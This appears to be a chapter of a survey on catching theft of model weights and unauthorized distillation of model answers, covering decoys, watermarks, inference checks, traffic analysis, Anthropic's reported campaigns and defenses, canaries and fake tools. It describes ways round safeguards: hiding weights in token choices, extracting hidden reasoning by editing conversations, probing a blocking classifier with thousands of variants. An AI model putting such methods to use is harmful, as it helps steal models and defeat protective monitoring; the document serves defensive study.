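There is no public evidence that decoys catch weight thieves. GreyNoise, Zenity and Wiz recorded people looking for free model access, credentials and computing power, but none of them describes an attempt to steal a developer's secret weights. Their decoys were also poor bait for a weight thief, because Ollama mostly runs models that anyone can download, and a LiteLLM gateway holds keys to other companies' models rather than the models themselves. A developer that caught a thief with an internal decoy would have good reason to keep quiet, since publicity would help the next thief avoid it. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence about how well internal decoys work, and no public test has confirmed or refuted the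 skepticism that RAND reports.

### Alarm credentials and planted API keys

An alarm credential is a password or key that opens nothing valuable and alerts the security team when anyone tries it. The developer leaves it where an intruder would look, such as in a configuration file or, judging by Wiz's findings, in the memory of a gateway program. Unlike a decoy file, it can still trigger an alert after the intruder has left, even if someone copies it and first tries it a month later from another country.

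The same idea could expose a proxy network that buys stolen API keys. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes an operation in which bots search for exposed AI servers, a second group of machines tests those servers, and a marketplace sells discounted access to more than 30 model providers. Pillar says this access is unauthorized. Its decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*.

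To plant a key, a developer would issue a working API key that belongs to no customer, limit its spending, and leave it on a decoy server. If a thief sells the key to a reseller, requests from the reseller's customers arrive under it. The developer can log the requests' content and network addresses, but those may not reveal which reseller is involved. To find out, the developer could buy access from several suspected resellers and send a different invented sentence through each. If one of those sentences arrives under the planted key, the reseller it was sent through is using the key.

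This may take many attempts, because a reseller can spread its requests over a large pool of keys. If it uses 200 keys equally often, each test has a 0.5% chance of arriving under the planted key, and it takes about 600 tests to have a 95% chance that at least one does. The developer can still find the reseller's other accounts by searching all its traffic for the invented sentences, but only an arrival under the planted key shows that the reseller uses a stolen one. Even then, the reseller may not have known that the key was stolen.

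It is unclear from public accounts whether any developer has done this. GreyNoise, Wiz and Zenity do not report following a planted key to a buyer. Resellers may also steal keys themselves. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found that some routers, which pass requests on to model providers, steal secrets from the traffic they carry. A customer who sends a password or key through such a router may be unknowingly supplying the market.

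### A different copy for each recipient

A developer can trace a leak by planting a different set of question-and-answer pairs in each business partner's copy of the model. A simpler way is to vary the weights directly. If 20 weights can each take either of two values that work equally well, the developer can make 2²⁰, or about a million, distinct copies. But quantization rounds the weights, so it could erase these tiny differences, though it does little harm to planted pairs.

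*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to research know-how rather than weights. Its five levels extend RAND's earlier framework. Level 4 includes a unique marker in each user's or team's copy of critical data, as well as "canary traps", which are slightly altered versions of training recipes, settings or internal documents. If one version appears outside the company, it points to the person or group that received it.

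Mistral's miqu-1-70b is the best-known leak of a shared model, and a mark may have played a part in it. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, a link to the files appeared on the message board 4chan the day they were uploaded, about January 28, 2024. Users soon suspected the model was Mistral's because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's other models, and some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

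Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. He called the model a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old one, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could start working with a few selected customers. Mensch seems not to have demanded that Hugging Face remove the files. A comment under the upload, apparently by Mensch, suggested that the poster "might consider attribution".

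In his statement, Mensch did not say what the watermark was, whether each customer had a different one, or whether it identified the source. Mistral had only a few early-access customers, so it could have found the source from its records or by asking them. Mistral traced the leaked copy to a customer's employee, but the case is not evidence that per-recipient marks work.

Even a perfect mark shows only which recipient's copy got out. To find out whether an employee leaked it or an outsider stole it, the recipient needs its own access logs, and perhaps its own decoys.

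### Limiting and checking what leaves

A thief who avoids every decoy still has to move a very large file out of the protected system. RAND's security level 4 limits how fast data can leave, using hardware such as low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests a yearly total of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights, so a full copy would take 20 years. However, a thief might settle for a compressed copy or part of the model, so RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file. A thief could then get a useful copy out in two years or less.

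Such a limit works even against an insider who knows where all the decoys are, but it does not show who is stealing. It is also hard to apply to a popular chatbot. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year is 50 gigabytes, while a large service may exchange hundreds of gigabytes with its users every day.

A thief who controls the server that runs the model can hide the weights in this traffic. For example, when "big" and "large" are both plausible next words in an answer, the server can write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer then reads the bits from the answers. Each answer looks normal, and the thief never touches a decoy.

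Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking a model's answers against what it should have written. Software picks each token using random-looking numbers calculated from a starting value called a seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same tokens again. A separate, trusted server recalculates the choice at every position in a random sample of logged answers and looks for differences. It can check a whole answer in one pass, which is much faster than generating it.

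Honest servers also produce some differences, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. This can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The checker therefore estimates how likely an honest server is to produce each token and accepts those above a threshold. A thief can send no information at a position where the checker would accept only one token, one bit where it would accept two, and three bits where it would accept eight. The total over an answer is an upper limit on how much any attack can send without producing a token that fails the check.

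With one Qwen model of 30 billion weights, the method cut the possible leak to less than 0.5% of the information sent. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The estimate assumes that the thief cannot tamper with the checking server or the logs, predict which answers the server will check, or get data out by another route.

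The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in its abstract but below 0.01% in its list of contributions. The difference matters because the method judges each token separately. If errors are independent, a 0.01% rate would flag at least one token in about 5% of honest 500-token answers, and a 1% rate would do so in more than 99%. Rinberg and colleagues let each developer decide how many flagged tokens should raise an alarm.

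Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. Over 250 answers, it flagged at least 98% of honest servers. It also missed every server running the simpler of two attacks. Their alternative keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

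new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains a difference of a kind that rounding seldom causes, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a difference, and λ sets how much each answer changes the score. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, an answer with such a difference multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. On an honest server, the score stays the same on average (0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1), but four answers in a row with such a difference raise it from 1 to 915. The full method averages seven such scores and adjusts λ as it goes.

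The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that score, however long the monitoring lasts. There is another 1 in 200 chance that the estimate of q is too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This limit holds only while the prompts and software resemble those used to estimate q.

In tests on four models, the new rule flagged no honest servers. It caught every thief who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can limit changes to near-ties between tokens, so that they look like rounding errors. The rule caught this thief every time on one Qwen model at 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On another, where honest differences were more common, it never caught the thief within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

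At that rate, a service sending out a terabyte of text a day, or roughly 250 billion tokens, would leak just under a gigabyte a day. A one-terabyte file would take almost three years to leak, and a copy compressed to a quarter of the size would take about nine months. Small secrets are much harder to protect. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in only about 8,400 tokens, and the key could be all that a thief with an encrypted copy of the weights still needs.

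## Recognizing distillation from API traffic

Limiting what leaves a server helps against theft of the weights, but a distiller collects only the answers that the developer sells. The developer's main evidence is its log of API traffic, which records what each account asked, when, from which network address and on whose payment card. The log may show that someone is harvesting answers on a large scale, but identifying the company responsible takes different evidence.

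### Signals in the traffic

A company that distills a model usually wants training data for particular skills, so the requests from its accounts concentrate on those skills. The same number of ordinary customers would ask about a much wider range of subjects. The distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 mostly targeted coding, tool use and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own.

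The prompts also tend to resemble each other, because a program writes them from a template and changes only the subject or the numbers. A developer can look for groups of similar prompts by comparing their wording, or by converting each prompt into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

Requests for reasoning traces are another sign of distillation. Anthropic shows customers at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, and the full version is more useful for training a copy. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports a test by Anthropic that compared the two. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%.

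According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later campaign by Alibaba that added a fixed instruction to every request. Once an analyst has spotted such an instruction, they can easily find the other requests that contain it.

New customers typically start with light usage, so an account that runs at its limit from the first day stands out. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for such accounts and comparing subscriptions with usage. A subscription costs the same however much its owner uses it, and the agencies report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share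 them among teams of developers. If a subscription is in use day and night, several people or a program may be using it.

The strongest signals come from comparing accounts. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic found accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It took this as a sign of load balancing, in which software spreads requests over many accounts to get more answers and attract less attention.

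None of these signals is enough on its own to identify distillation. Suppose a university team opens an account to test Claude on 10,000 math problems. Its prompts would be nearly identical, concern one skill, and ask for step-by-step solutions, and the new account would run at full speed until the test was over. But the team would have no reason to spread the problems over 300 accounts in different names.

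Some assumed numbers show how much the combination matters. Say that one customer in 10,000 is harvesting answers, whether through one account or many, and that a certain kind of prompt is 20 times as common among harvesters as among other customers. The odds that a customer who sends it is a harvester are

1/10,000 × 20 = 1/500

so about 99.8% of the customers who send it are innocent. Now suppose the same customer's accounts share payment cards under unrelated names, which is 100 times as common among harvesters, and start and stop together, which is 50 times as common. The odds become

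1/10,000 × 20 × 100 × 50 = 10

or ten to one that the customer is harvesting.

Multiplying like this assumes that the signals are independent. If accounts that share a card usually start and stop together because one company's staff use them during office hours, the timing adds no evidence, and the odds fall to one to five. Near-identical prompts can also mislead, because a popular coding tool puts the same long instructions in front of every request, so thousands of unrelated customers may appear to share a template.

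### Why tests on single accounts fail

Researchers were looking for suspicious query patterns before chatbots became popular. In *PRADA* (2019), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues tried to protect image classifiers, which label pictures. Copying methods at the time generated many artificial pictures by slightly altering earlier ones. PRADA measures the distance between each new picture from a customer and the most similar picture the customer has already sent. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when a customer's distances depart too far from it.

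A per-account test works only if the distiller sends its queries from one account. Suppose it spreads 1,000 near-identical prompts over 500 accounts, two to each. The whole log then contains 499,500 pairs of similar prompts, but only 500 of those pairs have both prompts in the same account. A per-account test can therefore use only about 0.1% of the pairs, and two similar prompts from one customer are not unusual.

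Proxy networks supply the accounts, which they open under false identities or access with stolen keys. The developer sees only the proxy's account and IP address, and the address may belong to an ordinary home connection. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one the company bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

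Because of this mixing, even a single account may have several users. While investigating a grant application for research on poxviruses, Anthropic found that the account behind it was a reseller's relay. More than a dozen unrelated customers had used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages within days. A test that averages over such an account would blend a distiller's requests with everyone else's.

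To find a campaign, the developer has to pool requests from accounts that appear unrelated and look for what connects them. A distiller can also spread its traffic over several developers and cloud platforms, so each sees only part of it. The agencies therefore advise AI companies, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare what they observe.

Some harvesting leaves no unusual traffic. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. Those users were asking questions for their own purposes, so their prompts didn't follow a common template or focus on a narrow set of skills.

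### The campaigns that companies have reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but many take longer because they must first check that their software still works.

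By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies, and it gave figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | About 860 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | About 6 in that period |
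| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Unknown |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | About 280, counting only the extraction of reasoning |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

The averages in the last column, calculated from Anthropic's figures, show why per-account limits do little against distillation. A programmer whose coding agent sends a request at every step can make several hundred requests a day. Even at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's campaign would not have looked extraordinary in any one account, and Xiaomi's accounts were less active than those of many ordinary users.

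The totals cover periods too different in length to be ranked against each other. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks come to about 860,000 a day, over three times Moonshot's average if Moonshot was active throughout the three months. The totals also don't measure how fast distillation is growing. The five September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total, but Anthropic gave no dates for the February campaigns, and its detection may have improved in between.

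An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and it had Claude grade other models' answers. Moonshot's account total for the ten days comes from customers' requests it was forwarding to Claude, at least some of which it saved. The counts measure unauthorized use of Claude better than they measure how much any company's model learned from it.

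OpenAI and Google also said in February that they had been victims of distillation attacks, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Google cited one attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, which is less than an hour of Alibaba's traffic at its peak. Anthropic says OpenAI has been drawing attention to the practice since early 2025.

The US agencies assert that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, though some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. Five of the six are also among Anthropic's seven. If the agencies relied on information from the AI companies, that overlap is not independent confirmation.

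### From a campaign to a company

A cluster of accounts with the same template and payment cards is good evidence of a coordinated campaign, but a reseller, a start-up or a large laboratory could be running it. Anthropic named the companies using network addresses, request metadata, outside observations and clues from the servers and services involved. It reports "high confidence" in each attribution.

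The strength of this evidence varied. Anthropic says it used metadata, the technical details that accompany each request, to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek. For Moonshot, it says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it cites metadata and infrastructure, and says the timing fitted the company's public product plans. Timing is weaker evidence because AI companies release models so often that some launch will follow almost any burst of traffic.

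| Evidence | Does it help detect a campaign? | Does it help identify the company? | An innocent or misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical prompts about a narrow skill | Yes | No | A benchmark test or a popular application |
| Requests to write out reasoning | Yes | No | A developer's ordinary prompt template |
| New accounts at full use | Yes | No | A business moving its product to a new model |
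| Shared cards and synchronized timing | Yes | Only by linking the accounts to each other | One employer's staff |
| Metadata that matches named staff | Seldom | Yes | An employee's private project, or false details |
| Network addresses and infrastructure | Yes, by linking accounts | Yes, if the company controls them | Several customers sharing one proxy network |
| Timing that fits a product launch | Seldom | Weakly | Coincidence |
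| Observations by other companies | Yes | Yes | Both companies relying on the same mistaken clue |

Shared proxy networks make it especially hard to attribute traffic to a company. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used two main pools of accounts and moved to the second when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing all of such an account's traffic to one company would overstate that company's share and miss the others, so investigators have to attribute individual requests.

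A company that asks Claude to help build a distillation system may reveal its plans in the request. Anthropic describes SenseTime using Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, and Zhipu employees choosing other models because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic does not explain how it learned this.

The MiniMax case from September rests more on inference. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect conversations for training. That is plausible, but a company could also hide its ownership of a reseller because the resale itself breaks Anthropic's rules.

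These attributions are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, and outsiders cannot reproduce most of them because Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it has without publishing the requests or the metadata.

### The October 2026 defenses

If a developer only detects and bans distillers' accounts, a proxy network can quickly replace them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) describes measures that also make each account less useful to a distiller. The company said early evidence showed a drop of about 90% to 99% in the data that distillers harvested. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same finding expressed as a ratio.

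The Claude API gives customers Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and their software sends it back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user who edited the earlier conversation could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. To prevent this, the API now checks that everything before the reasoning is unchanged and returns an error if it isn't.

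Anthropic first applied this check to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On the later models Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the check applies to all API accounts. On several recent models, Claude can read a piece of reasoning only for the account that created it or a linked account, which makes it harder for a distiller to continue harvested conversations after a ban.

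Another measure is a classifier, a program that blocks requests it judges to be attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Distillers disguise such requests and try many variations. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and then based a larger campaign on the few that worked. A run of failed attempts like this is itself a sign of distillation. According to 许, accounts that keep trying now face stricter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in categories where the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

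The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Some accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can stay open if their owners verify their identity.

The size of the reduction is Anthropic's own estimate. As Radar Digital notes, it covers reasoning taken by users Anthropic identified as distillers, so it would miss anyone whose new methods went undetected. Anthropic acknowledges that no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker has yet tested the full set of defenses, and that it does not know how long the results will last. Distillers can also turn to another company's model, or settle for summaries and final answers. The student model Anthropic trained on summaries still scored 71.8%.

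This defense also burdens legitimate developers, because many of their programs edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation, insert a reminder or change the available tools. Anthropic tells them to adapt their software or let the API discard the affected reasoning. Discarding it can greatly increase the amount of text that Claude produces and developers pay for. According to 许, Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

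Harmless prompts can also trigger the classifier. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists examples such as prompts that ask for a scratchpad the model fills in before answering, a "reasoning" field in structured output, or a running log of the model's thoughts. Developers have used such prompts for years to improve answers. Anthropic advises them to ask for a short explanation instead. Developers pay the same for a blocked request of this type as for any other, even though they receive no answer.

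### What a 0.1% error rate means

Radar Digital and 许 give Anthropic's rate of "below 0.1%" without saying what it is a percentage of. It is probably the share of innocent requests that the classifier wrongly blocks, because the developer guide describes both refusals and charges request by request. It is unlikely to be the share of innocent customers who lose their accounts, since Anthropic says it bans accounts when it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a campaign or other unauthorized use.

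Suppose a service receives 300 million requests a day, 3 million of them for distillation, and the classifier catches all 3 million. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 297,000 of the 297 million innocent requests. Innocent requests then make up about 9% of all flags.

Now suppose that only 30,000 of the 300 million requests are distillation. The classifier still flags about 300,000 innocent requests, but these are now 91% of all flags, or more if it misses some of the distillation. The drop from 3 million to 30,000 is 99%, the upper end of the reduction Anthropic reports. A defense that reduces distillation this much makes each remaining flag much weaker evidence against the person who triggered it, unless the false-positive rate also falls.

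If "0.1%" instead meant the share of blocked requests that were innocent, only about 3,000 out of 3 million blocked requests would be mistakes. A company that publishes such a rate should therefore state what it is a percentage of.

A developer could reduce false accusations by waiting for several flags from the same account, but the classifier's errors are rarely independent. If they were, an innocent account that sent 100 requests would have only about a 7 in 100 million chance of collecting five or more flags. In practice, a customer whose software asks for a "reasoning" field in every answer may trigger the classifier on all 100 requests, and those flags show only that the customer used the same template each time. Shared payment cards or coordinated timing across accounts would be better supporting evidence, because the wording of a prompt cannot produce them.

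## Canary text, fake tools and altered answers

A developer can use API logs to show that someone harvested a model's answers, but not that another model learned from them. To show that, the developer has to put something recognizable into the answers and look for it in the suspect model. Google tried this on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and made the test public in February 2011.

### Google's test of Bing

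In 2010, Google noticed that Bing was returning surprisingly good results for unusual misspellings. When someone typed "torsoraphy", Google corrected it to "tarsorrhaphy", a medical procedure, and listed a Wikipedia article first. Bing listed the same article first without correcting the spelling. In October, Google also saw a marked rise in the overlap between the two engines' top ten results, according to Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*.

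Google then invented about 100 queries that almost nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag". Before the test, these queries produced no results on either engine, or a few poor ones. Google wrote special code to place an unrelated page at the top of its own results for each query. One of these pages was a theater seating chart, NDTV reported. On December 17, about 20 Google engineers began running the queries at home and clicking the top result. They used Microsoft's Internet Explorer with the Bing toolbar and a feature called Suggested Sites turned on. By December 31, some of the planted pages had appeared on Bing for the same queries. Google found this for 7 to 9 of the roughly 100 queries, depending on when it checked.

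Microsoft did not dispute the matches. Stefan Weitz, a director at Bing, told Search Engine Land that data from customers who had opted in to programs like the toolbar was "one of many input signals", and that Google's experiment looked like a hack to manipulate those signals. Harry Shum, who ran Bing, called the matches outliers and said that browsing data was one of more than 1,000 signals, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Bing VP Denies Copying Google Search Results*. "We do not copy results from any of our competitors," his colleague Yusuf Mehdi wrote in a post quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft: Google Worried About Bing* (2011).

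Google and Microsoft disagreed less about the facts than about what counts as "copying". Only Google's results linked "hiybbprqag" to the planted page, so Bing must have got the link from there. It could have come through the engineers' toolbars, as Microsoft implied, or Bing could have read Google's results directly. Google could have tested which explanation was right by having its engineers search for only half of the planted queries. Bing could have found the planted results for the other half only by reading Google's results directly. Search Engine Land did not mention such a control group.

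The test also provides little evidence of how much Bing relied on Google for ordinary searches. An invented query leaves a search engine with no other information, so even a minor signal can decide the result. More than 90 of the planted pages never appeared, although Bing was evidently receiving the data. A developer that finds none of its canaries in a suspect model therefore has only weak evidence that no copying occurred.

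Amit Singhal, who oversaw Google's ranking algorithm, compared the queries to marked bills. Publishers of maps and directories have long planted false entries to detect copying, and courts have had to decide what copied entries prove.

### Measuring what a model remembers

Unlike a search engine, which either lists the planted page or does not, a language model can weakly memorize a canary without ever repeating it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure of this, called exposure, to test whether models memorize private details in their training data, such as credit card numbers.

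Suppose a developer picks six digits at random and plants the sentence "The archive's access code is 482719". There are a million possible codes. The tester has the suspect model calculate the probability of the sentence with each code and ranks the codes from most to least likely. The exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If the planted code ranks first, the exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9. If it ranks 1,000th, the exposure is about 10, and if it ranks 500,000th, in the middle of the list, the exposure is 1.

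Since the developer chose the digits at random, a model that was not trained on the canary is equally likely to put the planted code at any rank. The chance that it reaches an exposure of e or more is therefore about 2⁻ᵉ, so an exposure of 10 has a p-value of about 0.001. This would not hold for a code picked by hand, such as "123456", because many models would rank it near the top even without training on the canary.

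Ranking a million sentences requires the model's probabilities, which a rival's API rarely provides in full. A tester who can get some of them can compare the canary's probability with those of 1,000 other codes drawn at random. If the canary's is the highest, the p-value is 1 in 1,001.

Large models are trained on so much text that they barely memorize a sentence that appears only once. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repetition a canary needs to be detectable. A copyright trap is an invented passage that an author hides in a published work to find out later whether an AI company trained on it. The researchers put traps into books in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Even traps of medium length repeated 100 times were undetectable. Longer traps repeated 1,000 times looked more familiar to the model than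 similar passages outside its training data in 75% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. One such trap is very weak evidence, so an author would need many.

Distillation should need fewer copies of the canary, because a student's training set is much smaller than the trillions of tokens used to train a large model from scratch. But the distiller still has to receive the canary often enough. If Anthropic had put one in every 10,000th answer, the 13 million exchanges it attributes to MiniMax would have contained about 1,300 copies, and honest customers would have received it at the same rate.

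### Invented facts instead of random strings

Repeating a canary makes a model more likely to memorize it, but the extra copies are also easier to detect and remove. AI companies routinely deduplicate training data, deleting repeated passages to save computing time and improve the model, so a canary that appeared 1,000 times may then appear only once. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that a model generates a sequence that appears ten times in its training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once.

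Varying the copies of a trap helps them survive deduplication that looks for exact matches. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye replaced four tokens in each copy of a trap used in fine-tuning. The chance of telling a trap from an unseen passage fell only from 90% to 87%. Software that looks for near-duplicates could still find such copies.

Many data-cleaning programs automatically discard text with high perplexity, such as a string of random characters or the gibberish questions in some planted fingerprints. A distiller may also have another model rewrite all the harvested answers in a different style, which would probably remove a meaningless string.

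*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) watermarks training data with passages about things that do not exist, each given several invented attributes. The passages can state the same facts in completely different words, so they resemble ordinary text and contain little repetition for deduplication to detect. Models still remembered the facts after further training, and a tester could check for them by asking questions through an API, without seeing any probabilities.

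A developer can calculate the false-positive rate if it picks the facts at random. Suppose the fictitious mineral has five attributes, such as a melting point and a place of discovery, each drawn from 100 plausible values. An unrelated model that guesses has a 1% chance of getting each one right, and would get three or more right about once in 100,000 tests. An invented name that resembles a real mineral's would invalidate this calculation, because a model could then base its answers on training data about the real one.

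A distiller could filter out invented facts by discarding passages about things that no reference work mentions, though this would also remove some true but obscure material. Invented facts can also mislead readers. A random string in an answer looks like a glitch, but a customer may believe an invented melting point and put it in a report.

That customer may also publish it. Once a canary is on the public web, any company that collects web pages can train on it without using the developer's API, so the canary is no longer evidence of distillation. This has happened to the word "hiybbprqag". In December 2010, only Google's results connected it with anything, but news articles about the test have since repeated it many times. A developer therefore needs a supply of unused canaries and should search the web for each one before relying on it. Finding nothing is reassuring, but the canary could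 still be in a private collection of customers' conversations.

### The fake tools in Claude Code

A canary can also be a fake tool. An AI agent receives a list of tools with its instructions, including each tool's name, description and required inputs. To read a file, for example, the model writes a request to the file-reading tool, and the customer's software carries it out. A developer can add a tool that does not exist to the list. If a rival's model later requests that tool, even though it was not on any list the model received, the model probably learned from the developer's traffic.

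On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its command-line coding tool, in a file included with the program's public download. The programmer alex000kim, who uses Claude Code daily, was among those who went through the code.

Claude Code has a setting to counter distillation. When it is on, Claude Code adds a field with the value "fake_tools" to its requests to Anthropic's server. Anthropic can switch the setting on or off remotely, and it applies only to people using Claude Code itself with Anthropic's own API.

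alex000kim writes that the field causes the server to insert decoy tool definitions into Claude's instructions without telling the user, so as to pollute the data of anyone recording the traffic. That is a reasonable reading of the name, but it is an inference. Only the program on the customer's computer leaked. The server's code did not, so the leak does not reveal what the fake tools are called, how many there are, how often Claude receives them, or whether the server acts on the field at all.

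If the server adds the fake tool definitions after a request arrives, someone recording on the customer's side would see only their effects on Claude's answers, such as an attempt to use one of the tools. Even if the recording did include the definitions, a student model trained on it might not learn them, because fine-tuning often trains a student to predict only the answers, not the instructions that came before them. A fake tool that Claude never uses would therefore leave little trace in the student. The trap works best if Claude sometimes uses the tool, but for honest users that wastes a step and could confuse their software.

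Fake tools work less well as traps once people know about them. A distiller who knows they exist can look for unfamiliar tool names and delete them. alex000kim thought that anyone serious about distilling Claude Code's traffic could get around the setting after studying the source code for about an hour, and that "the real protection is probably legal, not technical". If a fake tool's name became public, other models could also learn it from web pages, as with any canary.

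But a trap can still work after its method becomes public if the details stay secret. It is now public that Anthropic may plant fake tools, but the leaked setting doesn't list their names. A server could choose new names every week or different names for each group of accounts, so a distiller would have to check every tool in the recordings. A trap that depends on nobody suspecting it stops working once the method leaks.

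### Answers that make poor training data

The leak exposed a second measure, limited to Anthropic's own staff, in which the server replaces Claude's text between tool uses with a summary. This would give a distiller less to learn from, though it would not mark a copy. Other methods go further and try to make the answers harmful to train on but still useful to a reader.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing how the software picks each token. The developer cannot see the distiller's student model, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It makes a second copy of the proxy and shifts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that most worsens its performance on, for example, math problems. At each step, it compares the probabilities that the two proxies assign to each possible next token. If the worsened proxy gives a token a higher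 probability than the original does, training on that token would push a student toward the worsened version.

The software then adds this difference to the teacher's usual preference:

score = log p(token) / τ + λ × Δ(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability, τ is the temperature (which controls how random the choice is), Δ is the estimated harm to a student, and λ sets how strongly the method acts. The software turns the scores back into probabilities. When λ = 0, it samples as usual.

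For example, suppose the teacher is choosing between two ways to begin the next step of a solution, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Training on the first would help a student a little (Δ = −0.5), and training on the second would harm it (Δ = 1). With τ and λ both at 1, the probability of the second rises from 40% to 75%. One such choice has little effect, but thousands of them can produce a training set from which a student learns bad habits.

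The drawback is that the teacher no longer outputs the words it scores highest. A λ large enough to affect the student much also damages the answers. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* and found that antidistillation sampling often produced unnatural or incoherent text at settings strong enough to work. Both paying customers and distillers would notice such text.

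Their own method doesn't change the teacher model. After the teacher writes its reasoning trace and answer, a second model follows instructions to rewrite the trace so that it is less useful for training, while keeping the answer correct and the text coherent. To find good instructions, the researchers had a language model propose several, trained proxy students on the resulting traces, and measured how far each student's accuracy fell. They then gave the scores to the language model so it could propose better instructions, and repeated the process.

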